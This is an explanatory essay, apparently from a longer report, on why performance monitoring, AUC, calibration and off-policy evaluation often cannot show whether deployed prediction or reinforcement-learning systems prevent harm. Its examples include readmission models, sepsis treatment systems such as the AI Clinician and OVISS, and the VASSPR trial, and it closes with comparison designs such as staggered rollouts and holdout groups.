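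If no treatment is the default, λ = 1, and each outcome's utility is its rank, then no treatment scores 3.5, strong antibiotics score between 2.5 and 2.83, and weak antibiotics score between 2.67 and 2.83. The ranking isn't circular, but the trial data can't settle which antibiotic comes second. All three treatments have the same average utility, but the default scores highest because only departures from it can be penalised. A harm penalty therefore favours existing practice, which is a serious drawback if existing practice is bad.

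### Harm over a series of decisions

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the penalty to systems that act repeatedly. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but each time it leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and halves the average harm rate, from 1/2 to 1/4. They reduce each step's outcome by an amount proportional to the estimated harm rate, then train the system on the adjusted outcomes.

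To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues have to assume how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are correlated. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Surgery then harms 36 per cent of patients if the two outcomes are uncorrelated, and 13 per cent if their correlation is 0.9. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't identify the correlation, and recommend trying a range of values to see whether the conclusions change.

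Their definition also compares outcomes only at the step when the system acts. In the earlier back-pain example, exercises brought fewer pain-free days than rest and painkillers in the first week but more over four weeks. If each step is a week, a patient who follows that pattern counts as harmed in the first week, and the system is penalized for assigning exercises even though they are better for her over the month.

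## Why performance over time does not show whether harm was prevented

The harm rates that Li and colleagues estimate depend partly on outcomes nobody observed. An operator usually has a record only of what did happen, such as the accuracy of each month's predictions, the reward the system earned, and the number of patients who died or returned to hospital. Performance monitoring, which measures such things repeatedly once a system is in use, catches many faults. But a system can have a good record whether it prevents harm, has no effect or causes harm.

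### What monitoring detects

Suppose a hospital uses software to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. The laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, and the software rates nearly everyone as high risk. A daily count of high-risk patients would reveal the broken input within hours. Monitoring can also show that the software has become less accurate for women than for men, or that fewer mothers are listening each week in a system like SAHELI.

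*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) defines concept drift as a change in the process that generates the data, P(X, Y), where X is people's characteristics and Y is their outcomes. Drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Sometimes only the mix of people changes. If the hospital starts admitting older patients, P(X) changes, but the risk for a patient of a given age and condition may stay the same.

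*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) points out that some shifts in the data do not significantly reduce a model's performance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore propose separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance. They cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment, so many operators may be missing even the faults that monitoring can catch.

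### Control charts and their alarms

The standard monitoring tool is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. IEEE's *Control charts* describes it as a plot of a measurement over time around a centre line that represents the process average. Control limits lie three standard deviations above and below that line, and a point outside them raises an alarm.

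Suppose the hospital discharges 400 patients a month and 20 per cent of them normally return. Chance alone makes the monthly rate vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so the limits are 14 and 26 per cent. According to SQC Online's *About Control Charts*, limits of this kind give a false alarm 0.27 per cent of the time, or about once in 370 months.

Limits set wide enough to give few false alarms are also slow to detect real changes. Ontario Tech University's *Statistical quality control tipsheet* gives the average wait for an alarm as 1/p points, where p is the probability that a point falls outside the limits. If the hospital's true rate rises to 22 per cent, the rate recorded in any one month has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding the upper limit. The alarm then takes about 40 months on average, and by that time about 320 extra patients have returned to hospital.

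An operator can detect more by also looking for patterns across the points. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that a process may have gone wrong even if every point is inside the limits, for example if 25 points in a row lie above the centre line and the next five lie below it. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up deviations from the target, so small but persistent ones accumulate. At a true rate of 22 per cent, the expected sum after a year is 24 percentage points, while chance alone would typically produce about 7.

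Both charts detect change relative to the period that set the centre line. If the hospital sets that line using the software's first six months, and the software was harmful from the first day, the line already includes the harm. Neither chart will signal a problem as long as the harm continues at the same rate.

### A flat count of harms

Even a chart of deaths or injuries doesn't show whether a system prevented harm, because it includes only outcomes that occurred.

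Here is an invented series for a hospital that introduces a system at the start of year 2. The last three columns give possible counts for the same hospital without the system.

| Year | Recorded harms | Without it: flat | Without it: rising | Without it: falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 140 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 70 |
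| 5 | 100 | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| **Net harms prevented** | | 0 | 200 | −100 |

The system may have prevented 200 harms if patients were becoming sicker each year, or caused 100 if a new drug was making treatment safer. A falling count is equally ambiguous, because harms might have fallen faster without the system.

A longer record from before year 2 would help. If harms had been rising by 20 a year for a decade, the rising column would be the most plausible of the three. It would still be a forecast, and the trend might have ended for an unrelated reason in the year the system arrived. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) lists general trends and simultaneous policy changes as well-known sources of bias in before-and-after comparisons.

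Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 characteristics of each student in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the student's chance of graduating on time. The department maintained that the predictions could lead to interventions that keep students in school. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no guidelines for acting on them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. Graduation figures alone therefore can't show whether the predictions helped.

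In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. They question how much individual predictions add where inequality largely determines outcomes. They write that their argument holds even if the predictions are highly accurate and effective interventions exist.

### Discrimination and calibration

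Operators of prediction software mostly monitor its accuracy, of which there are two main kinds. One is discrimination, which is how well a model separates people who will have an outcome from people who won't. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For a model that predicts return to hospital, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who returned was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

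A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates. For example, 20 per cent of the patients it gives a 20 per cent risk will return. Halving every prediction would ruin its calibration but leave its AUC unchanged, because the ranking of patients would stay the same.

Both measures compare predictions with outcomes, and both become hard to interpret when the predictions change the outcomes. Researchers call this influence performativity. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts default. The extra cost may cause the default, making the prediction self-fulfilling. A prediction can also be self-negating, as when a warning that a patient is likely to be hospitalized leads to a follow-up visit that keeps the patient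 out of hospital.

### A harmful model and a beneficial one

Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only patients with a good predicted outcome. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they still get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helps.

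In an invented example, half of patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 per cent survive with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 per cent survive with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without it.

The second case is the readmission software. Before the hospital used it, no patients had follow-up appointments. Now the half that the model flags as high risk get one. The appointments cut their readmission rate from 40 to 20 per cent, while the rate in the other half stays at 10 per cent.

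| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancer: survival, slow tumours** | 60% | 60% |
| **Cancer: survival, fast tumours** | 40% | 20% |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| **Hospital: readmission, flagged** | 40% | 20% |
| **Hospital: readmission, others** | 10% | 10% |
| Overall readmission | 25% | 15% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in an appendix that when a model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of two shares. For the cancer model, these are the share of survivors who have slow tumours and the share of those who die who have fast ones. At first, 60 of the 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of the 100 with fast tumours survive, so both shares are 60 per cent and the AUC is 0.60. After the change, 60 of the 80 survivors have slow tumours (75 per cent) and 80 of the 120 patients who die have fast ones (67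 per cent), so the AUC rises to 0.71.

The cancer model's AUC rose because using the model further harmed the group that was already worse off, while the readmission model's AUC fell because using it brought the high-risk group closer to the rest. A hospital that chose between them by the change in AUC would keep the harmful model and withdraw the helpful one.

Some real prognostic scores are meant to be used like the cancer model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The paper does not show that the score has harmed anyone. In its numerical experiments, harmful models raised the AUC, in some cases by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. The problem therefore doesn't require unusual conditions, but the experiments do not show how often it occurs in hospitals.

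Sometimes an operator can infer the effect from the change in AUC, given what the earlier practice was and who now gets the treatment.

| Who gets treatment now | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those likely to do well | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
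| Those at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The table works because only one group's treatment has changed, so a wider gap between the groups must come from that group. This requires two groups, the same mix of patients as before, and no other cause of changing outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking a model already deployed without a proper evaluation. For a new model, they would give randomly chosen caregivers access and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

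### Why stable calibration can mean no effect

Calibration is a better check than the AUC in the cancer case. The model predicts that 40 per cent of patients with fast tumours will survive, but only 20 per cent do, so a calibration check would reveal a problem. But the beneficial readmission model also fails this check, because it predicts a 40 per cent risk of readmission for a group in which only 20 per cent return. An operator therefore can't tell from a failed calibration check alone whether a model is helping or harming patients.

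Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated on past data and remains calibrated once doctors act on it, then it either did not change treatment or changed it without affecting outcomes. Calibration means that the prediction for each group equals that group's outcome rate. If the same prediction is calibrated both before and after deployment, the group's outcome rate has not changed. So if a hospital uses software to reduce readmissions and succeeds, the software's predictions will become too high.

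The theorem assumes that nothing else affects outcomes. Suppose an ageing population raises the flagged patients' risk of readmission without follow-up from 40 to 60 per cent, and the appointments bring it back to 40. The model looks perfectly calibrated even though the appointments prevent 20 readmissions for every 100 flagged patients. The appointments can also help some people in a group and harm an equal number of others, which leaves the group's readmission rate unchanged.

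### How updates break the series

The usual fix for poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. In the cancer case, the retrained model would predict 20 per cent survival for fast tumours, which is now correct. The centre would keep treating only slow tumours, and the model would be calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71. Gower-Winter and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it appears optimal on the data that its own use produces. Such a model needs no retraining. The cancer model is now stable in this sense, and as long as nothing else changes, the only evidence of the harm is in records from before the model was introduced.

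Retraining could also undo the readmission model's benefit. Suppose the hospital offers an appointment to anyone with a predicted risk above 30 per cent. After retraining, the model predicts 20 per cent for the patients it previously flagged, so they lose their appointments and 40 per cent of them are readmitted. The next retraining restores the appointments. The overall readmission rate would alternate between 15 and 25 per cent, and an average over several versions would not match the rate under any of them.

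Even an update that improves a model's predictions may not improve outcomes. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) tries to set limits on the effect of a model that has not been tested in a trial. It calls the assumption that a better model always leads to better outcomes "likely invalid outside a narrow range of settings". It instead assumes that, as a model's performance improves, people do better when its prediction for them is correct and worse when it is wrong. This would make sense if doctors trust a better model more and so are less likely to catch its mistakes. But the data cannot confirm this assumption, because each patient's outcome can be observed under only one model.

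### What Feng and colleagues would monitor

Researchers can at least separate a model's accuracy from the effects of the treatment it prompts. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a readmission model like the one above. A clinician sees each patient's predicted risk and then either schedules a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one.

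A common measure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who return. Suppose 40 per cent of flagged patients would return without an appointment and 20 per cent with one, and clinicians give appointments to 80 out of every 100. Then 16 of those 80 return, as do 8 of the other 20, so the positive predictive value is 24 per cent. The model still predicts what happens without an appointment as well as it did before, but someone who compared the 24 per cent with the original 40 per cent would conclude that it had deteriorated.

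Feng and colleagues therefore define accuracy by what would happen to patients under a specified treatment. They compare three criteria for monitoring it:

- The average predictive values for positive and negative predictions stay above set thresholds. Clinicians find this easy to interpret, but it can hide a decline in one group.
- The predictive values stay above thresholds within each of several chosen groups. This is stricter, but requires more data and a correction for running many tests.
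- For no group are the predicted risks more extreme than the true risks, beyond a small tolerance. This is the strictest criterion, and an alarm may mean only that the model was poorly calibrated for some small group from the start.

The data can come from ordinary practice or from randomising the appointments. In ordinary practice, clinicians may skip appointments for flagged patients who look healthier than their records suggest, so the 20 patients without an appointment may differ from the 80 with one. For the first two criteria, Feng and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. If one in five patients of a given kind goes without an appointment, each patient who goes without counts five times.

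This correction requires that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. A more accurate model makes this condition less likely to hold, because clinicians who trust the model give nearly every flagged patient an appointment. The correction also requires that the records contain everything that affects both the clinician's choice and the outcome, and nobody can verify this from the records. Randomising the appointments satisfies both conditions by design, but it denies some high-risk patients an appointment. The third criterion does not need the weights, but it still relies on complete records when the data come from ordinary practice.

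Feng and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of decline in the model's accuracy, varying the treatment affected, the group of patients and the size of the change. A chart that ignored the effect of the appointments raised the alarm fastest when the change affected all patients, partly because the appointments had already lowered its measure of accuracy. In other settings, it was among the slowest. Of the methods that corrected for treatment, the third criterion was consistently the best at detecting decline.

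Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients on the treatment that clinicians rarely chose, because it put more patients on that treatment, but slowed detection when the change affected the common treatment. For this model, Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to use the third criterion with data from ordinary practice. An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), supports using such data on the assumption that either the records are complete in the sense above or the bias in who gets treated stays constant over time. That bias may change if clinicians come to trust the model more.

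These methods provide useful information about the quality of predictions, but they don't measure the predictions' effect on patients. The third criterion could be met for years even if clinicians ignored every prediction. Feng and colleagues point out that measuring the overall effect on patients would require a different kind of randomisation. Access to the software would have to be randomised, because randomising appointments tests only the effect of an appointment.

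### Tests for performativity

An operator may not know whether predictions affect outcomes. Ordinary drift detectors can't show this because, as Gower-Winter and colleagues explain, they respond the same way whether the model or something else caused the change. Comparing the outcomes of flagged and unflagged patients can't show it either, because a good model flags people who would have done worse anyway.

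Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before deploying a model. In the hospital, a coin toss would decide whether the clinician sees "high risk" or "low risk" for each patient. If outcomes then differ significantly between the two groups, the predictions are affecting those outcomes.

Let α₀ and α₁ be the outcome rates under the two predictions. For the test they use, the estimated number of people needed in each group is

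N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where χ² is 3.841 at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If readmission is 40 per cent under one prediction and 20 per cent under the other, N is about 40. For rates of 20 and 19 per cent, it is about 12,000. The formula finds the size at which an average result just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it in 80 per cent of tests takes roughly twice as many people.

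Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available. They found an example in data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had randomised where recommended items appeared on the page. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52 per cent of the time.

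The method assumes that outcomes arrive promptly and are recorded accurately, and that predictions affect everyone in a similar way. If a "high risk" label helped younger patients as much as it harmed older ones, the averages would match and the test would detect no effect. A negative result therefore can't show that predictions have no effect. Random predictions are also hard to justify when a wrong one could lead a doctor to withdraw treatment.

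A positive result shows the average effect of randomly giving people one prediction instead of the other. A deployed model determines which people get each prediction, so the operator would still have to compare outcomes under the model with the baseline, for example by withholding the model from randomly chosen people.

Gower-Winter and colleagues devised a test called CheckerBoard for systems already in use. It divides cases into bands by some characteristic, gives every case in a band the same prediction for a while, and then swaps the predictions. If cases like those given a particular prediction become more or less common, the predictions are probably changing who turns up. In simulations with no such effect, the test still gave false positives up to 20 per cent of the time.

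### People and harms missing from the record

All these methods depend on who and what gets into the data. Suppose that each year 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients do badly, and half of them leave for another clinic before anyone records their outcome. The clinic's figures show 50 bad outcomes among 950 patients, or 5.3 per cent instead of 10, although nobody's health is better. Feng and colleagues list patients joining or leaving because of a model's performance as a possible source of bias in monitoring. Fybish and Susnjak describe a self-reinforcing version, in which a model's decisions reduce the number of people from some group in the next round of data until, in extreme cases, the group disappears. Comparisons between groups can then no longer show how its members are doing.

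Many harms to people who stay also go unrecorded. The inspector general's office at the US health department (HHS OIG) studied harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Its 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals' own surveillance systems missed half of the events, often because the hospitals defined harm narrowly. External regulators learn of even fewer of these events. Another HHS OIG report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals reported only 5 of the 15 recorded events that they had to report to outside authorities.

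The share of harms that hospitals miss can also change. In 2012 the same office put it at 86 per cent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. If 1,000 harms occurred in each of two years, a hospital that missed 86 per cent in the first and 49 per cent in the second would record 140 and then 510. Anyone relying on the recorded count would conclude that software introduced between those years had greatly increased harm, and would credit software with reducing harm if it led staff to file fewer reports.

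A prediction can affect whether an event counts as an outcome. Feng and colleagues note that emergency departments may be more likely to readmit a patient the model has rated high risk. The readmission then counts as a correct prediction, which raises the model's measured accuracy.

### When the watched metric is the reward

The operators of many sequential decision systems watch the same number that the system is built to maximise. Unlike a hospital's readmission rate, that number may not measure something the people affected care about. If it is minutes watched, a rise shows that the system is getting better at keeping people watching, which can be good or bad for them.

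A measure outside the reward, such as a survey of viewers' sleep, would provide a separate check. The check weakens if engineers keep only the changes that improve the survey results, because the survey then becomes part of what Gilbert and colleagues call human-driven RL. The engineers might end up selecting changes that drive the worst sleepers off the app before they are surveyed.

The four video-app policies from the earlier example could be four successive releases. A company that charted only watch time would record three improvements in a row, although only the first helped viewers and the last left them worse off than at the start.

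## Estimating a policy's effect from past records and from comparison groups

A chart of deaths or watch time shows results only for the policy in use. To estimate how people would have fared under another policy, an operator can use old records or withhold the system from some people. Researchers often start with old records because they are cheap to use and put nobody at risk.

Sepsis treatment is a good test of what records can show. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and many patients die. The reward in this research is usually survival or something close to it, which matters on all three accounts of welfare, so the main difficulty is estimating a treatment policy's effect.

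### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues describe how it works in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023). The system divides a patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states, which are clusters of similar vital signs and test results. It then chooses one of 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

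The reward is +100 for a patient who is alive after 90 days and −100 for one who has died. The algorithm uses hospital records to estimate the future reward of each action in each state. Its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

The patients in the records had received the treatments their doctors chose, not the ones this policy would have chosen. Komorowski and colleagues therefore had to use off-policy evaluation, which uses records produced under one policy to estimate how another would perform.

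### Reweighting old records

Importance weighting is a common method of off-policy evaluation. Like Feng and colleagues' correction for monitoring, it gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual, but the weight also depends on how likely the new policy is to choose that treatment. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20 out of 100 similar patients, and 15 of those 20 survived, as did 56 of the other 80. A new policy would give the drug to everyone. Each treated patient then counts five times and the others don't count at all, so the estimate is 75 survivors out of 100, compared with the 71 who actually survived.

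Over a series of decisions, the weights multiply. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the weight of a whole record as

ρ = [πₑ(a₀|s₀) / π_b(a₀|s₀)] × [πₑ(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × …

where π_b is the doctors' policy and πₑ is the policy under evaluation. If the new policy allows only one action in each state, a single disagreement reduces the weight of the entire record to zero.

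The number of usable records therefore falls quickly as steps are added. Suppose the doctors choose the policy's action 80 per cent of the time, independently at each step. After 20 steps, or a little over three days for the AI Clinician, only about 1 per cent of records match the policy at every step (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). Out of 10,000 patients, about 115 have usable records, and each stands in for about 87 people.

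In practice, some patients' records count much more than others. The AI Clinician's evaluation used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total of the weights, making the estimate steadier but somewhat biased. Suppose ten records match, one with a weight of 500 and nine with a weight of 10. Estimated survival is then at least 85 per cent if the first patient lived and at most 15 per cent if he died. The effective sample size, calculated with the standard formula (Σρ)² / Σρ², is 1.4 patients instead of 10.

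Researchers can instead model how patients respond to treatment and use the model to estimate the new policy's results. Riachi and colleagues explain that these estimates vary less but are biased if the new policy would put patients in situations that the doctors' policy seldom produced. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches, but they still depend on the effective sample size.

### Treatments that doctors rarely chose

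Riachi and colleagues describe another sepsis system, built by Raghu and colleagues, that recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. Its reward penalised high organ failure scores. Doctors had treated these patients aggressively, so the records linked aggressive treatment to poor rewards and included no similar patients who went without it.

The AI Clinician may have a related problem. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) summarises an argument by Jeter and colleagues that, for severely ill patients, the usual treatments have consistently low rewards, while rare ones can have high but unreliable estimates. For example, suppose 120 of 300 patients in some state survive on the usual vasopressor dose, and 2 of the 3 who got no vasopressor survive. A system that picks the treatment with the highest average survival would recommend no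 vasopressor, based on three people who may have been less ill than their records suggested.

Park and colleagues tested whether sepsis records contain enough information about treatment. They trained models on the records of 33,779 patients to predict how each patient's illness would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Giving the models the actual doses barely improved their predictions. Replacing those doses with another patient's, or with zero, made little difference.

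Doctors' choices varied, but Park and colleagues suggest that they varied too little to produce measurable differences in outcome. They acknowledge that their models may instead have failed to use the information. Either way, the result is a reason to distrust large benefits estimated from such records. Sivaraman and colleagues cite one estimate that sepsis models could cut mortality from about 13 to 5 per cent.

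Off-policy evaluation also assumes that doctors would follow the policy exactly. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to decide on paper how to treat real cases, with advice from the AI Clinician. Some ignored the advice, some relied on it, and others accepted one part and adjusted or delayed the rest. Patients would therefore receive a mixture of the AI Clinician's policy and their doctors' own decisions, and the old records do not contain that mixture. At the time, nobody had tested the AI Clinician on new patients.

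### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

In septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, doctors first give a vasopressor called norepinephrine and may then add a second, vasopressin, but it is unclear when they should add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, narrower study of this question, OVISS, which used reinforcement learning on records from 14,453 patients.

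The researchers derived a rule from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on the others, including 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere. Each hour, the rule decides whether to start vasopressin. In the outside hospitals, its choices differed from the doctors' as follows:

| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
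| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |

After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, those whose treatment matched the rule were less likely to die in hospital than those whose treatment differed (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40 per cent of patients whose treatment differed died, this odds ratio would correspond to about 35 per cent of those whose treatment matched.

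The reward was further from welfare than the AI Clinician's because it combined death with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and other measurements. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, report that a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1. They warn that many small rewards could outweigh a death. For example, 21 reductions would outweigh one before discounting. This is a possible flaw in how the rule was learned, but the odds ratio avoids it by counting deaths directly.

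### What an unrecorded difference could do

If the records omit something that influenced both the treatment and the patient's survival, unmeasured confounding biases the odds ratio, and more records of the same kind would not remove the bias. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it. Murray and colleagues point out that data on antibiotics and bacterial culture results were also missing.

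The bias could go either way. Doctors tend to add vasopressin when a patient is getting worse, which makes the drug look harmful. But a team that adds vasopressin early may also be quick to give antibiotics, which makes the drug look helpful. Doctors may also withhold vasopressin from a dying patient whose family has asked for comfort care, and that death makes the outcomes without the drug look worse.

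de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, found a very different pattern in the records of 155 patients at one hospital. Among the 57 patients whose treatment departed from the hospital's protocol, those who got vasopressin too early had more abnormal heart rhythms than those who should have had it but didn't (47 per cent against 13). The study warns that doctors' reasons for starting early could explain the difference.

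An E-value measures how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Because death was common among these patients, the risk ratio is approximated in the usual way, by the square root of the odds ratio. Inverting the odds ratio of 0.81 to get a value above 1 gives √(1/0.81) ≈ 1.11, which corresponds to the E-value of 1.46 that Murray and colleagues report. An unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it made death 1.46 times as likely and was 1.46 times as common among patients whose treatment differed from the rule.

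Whether such a factor could explain the whole result also depends on how common it is. Suppose late antibiotics raise the risk of death by 46 per cent, and that 50 per cent of patients whose treatment differed from the rule got them late, compared with 34 per cent of the others. This would produce a ratio of 1.06, a little over half of the apparent effect. Two or three such factors could account for all of it.

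Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested their method on an outcome that vasopressin shouldn't affect, whether a patient died in an odd or an even time block. This check can expose some faults in the analysis, but it would not detect bias from late antibiotics, which affect whether patients die but not whether they die in an odd or an even block.

*Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients* (White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues, 2025) analysed another 3,105 patients' records as though they came from a specified trial. It estimated that early vasopressin would reduce deaths in intensive care from 19.3 to 18.5 per cent. OVISS also estimated a benefit, but a much larger one. Both estimates could be biased if the two sets of records omit the same information.

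### The trial that followed

By May 2026, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review, had cited OVISS as part of the case for starting vasopressin earlier. In October, the medical journal JAMA published VASSPR, a randomised trial of early vasopressin. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that the trial included 3,959 adults at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho and found no significant difference in survival after 28 days. Other measures of recovery were also similar, though a form of shock caused by heart failure was slightly more common with early treatment.

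Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe a design in which each hospital's standard instructions were to add vasopressin once norepinephrine or its equivalent reached a threshold of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. Each hospital started with a randomly chosen threshold and switched to the other every month. Because every hospital used both, lasting differences between hospitals could not favour one threshold, and frequent switching limited the influence of seasons and trends. This design would work poorly for a video app, since viewers may carry habits from one month into the next.

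VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule, which considers many measurements rather than just one dose. A rule that chose the right patients could help even if early vasopressin for everyone did not. But the OVISS rule is not very selective. It gives vasopressin to 87 per cent of patients, so much of its expected benefit would have to come from using the drug earlier and more often.

The trial also does not rule out a small benefit from early vasopressin, though it is good evidence against a large one. Peltan and colleagues expected 2,050 patients, which would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33.0 to 27.6 per cent. The trial had nearly twice as many, so it could detect a fall of about 4 points, close to what an odds ratio of 0.81 would imply at that death rate. It had little chance of detecting the 0.9-point benefit that White and colleagues estimated. Doctors could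 also depart from the instructions, and some patients never needed enough norepinephrine for the threshold to matter, both of which would shrink the difference between the groups.

Nobody appears to have reported a randomised trial of the OVISS rule. Decentrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* lists a 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that was recruiting in March 2026. The pilot tests whether software in the hospital's record system can randomise the timing of vasopressin, which is a step towards such a trial. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. VASSPR does not show this either.

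### Before and after, with a control series

An operator who can't randomise can compare changes over time in two places, only one of which introduced the system. Suppose recorded harms at a hospital stay at 100 a year after it introduces a system, while harms at a similar hospital without the system rise from 80 to 96. The system prevented 16 harms a year if harms at the first hospital would otherwise have risen by the same number, and 20 if they would have risen by the same percentage.

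This design identifies the average effect in the place that adopted the system if the two places would otherwise have changed in the same way. As the example shows, "the same way" can mean by the same number or by the same percentage, and the operator has to decide which is more plausible. Several years of earlier data help by showing whether the two series used to move together. Researchers call the design with this longer record a controlled interrupted time series.

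As with a single series, another change, such as hiring more nurses, may have coincided with the system's arrival. The first hospital may also have bought the system because it had an unusually bad year, in which case harms would probably have fallen anyway. The second hospital is a bad control if the system affects it too, for example if the first hospital starts sending it the most difficult patients.

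### Staggered rollouts

An organisation that plans to give a system to all its clinics can introduce it to a few at a time, in random order. In each period, it compares the clinics that have the system with those still waiting. Random order matters because the keenest clinics might otherwise go first, and they may improve faster with or without the system. While some clinics are still waiting, this design identifies the average effect of having the system, assuming that the waiting clinics don't change their behaviour in anticipation.

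The analysis can go wrong if the effect grows with use. Suppose a system prevents 2 bad outcomes in a clinic's first year of using it and 6 in the second, and nothing else changes:

| Bad outcomes | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (starts in year 1) | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Clinic B (starts in year 2) | 20 | 20 | 18 |

In year 1, A improves by 2 while B stays the same, so comparing them gives the correct first-year effect. In year 2, B improves by 2 and A by 4. An analyst who used A as the comparison for B would conclude that the system had caused 2 bad outcomes at B. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing clinics only with those that have not yet started using the system, but the last clinics to start then have no comparison. For the same reason, analysts can't use this design to measure effects that appear only after every clinic has the system.

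### Lasting holdout groups

A holdout group is a set of people chosen at random to go without a system, or without a change to it. SAHELI's trials had such groups for six or seven weeks. A company can keep one for a year or more, for instance by leaving 1 per cent of its users on a chronological feed.

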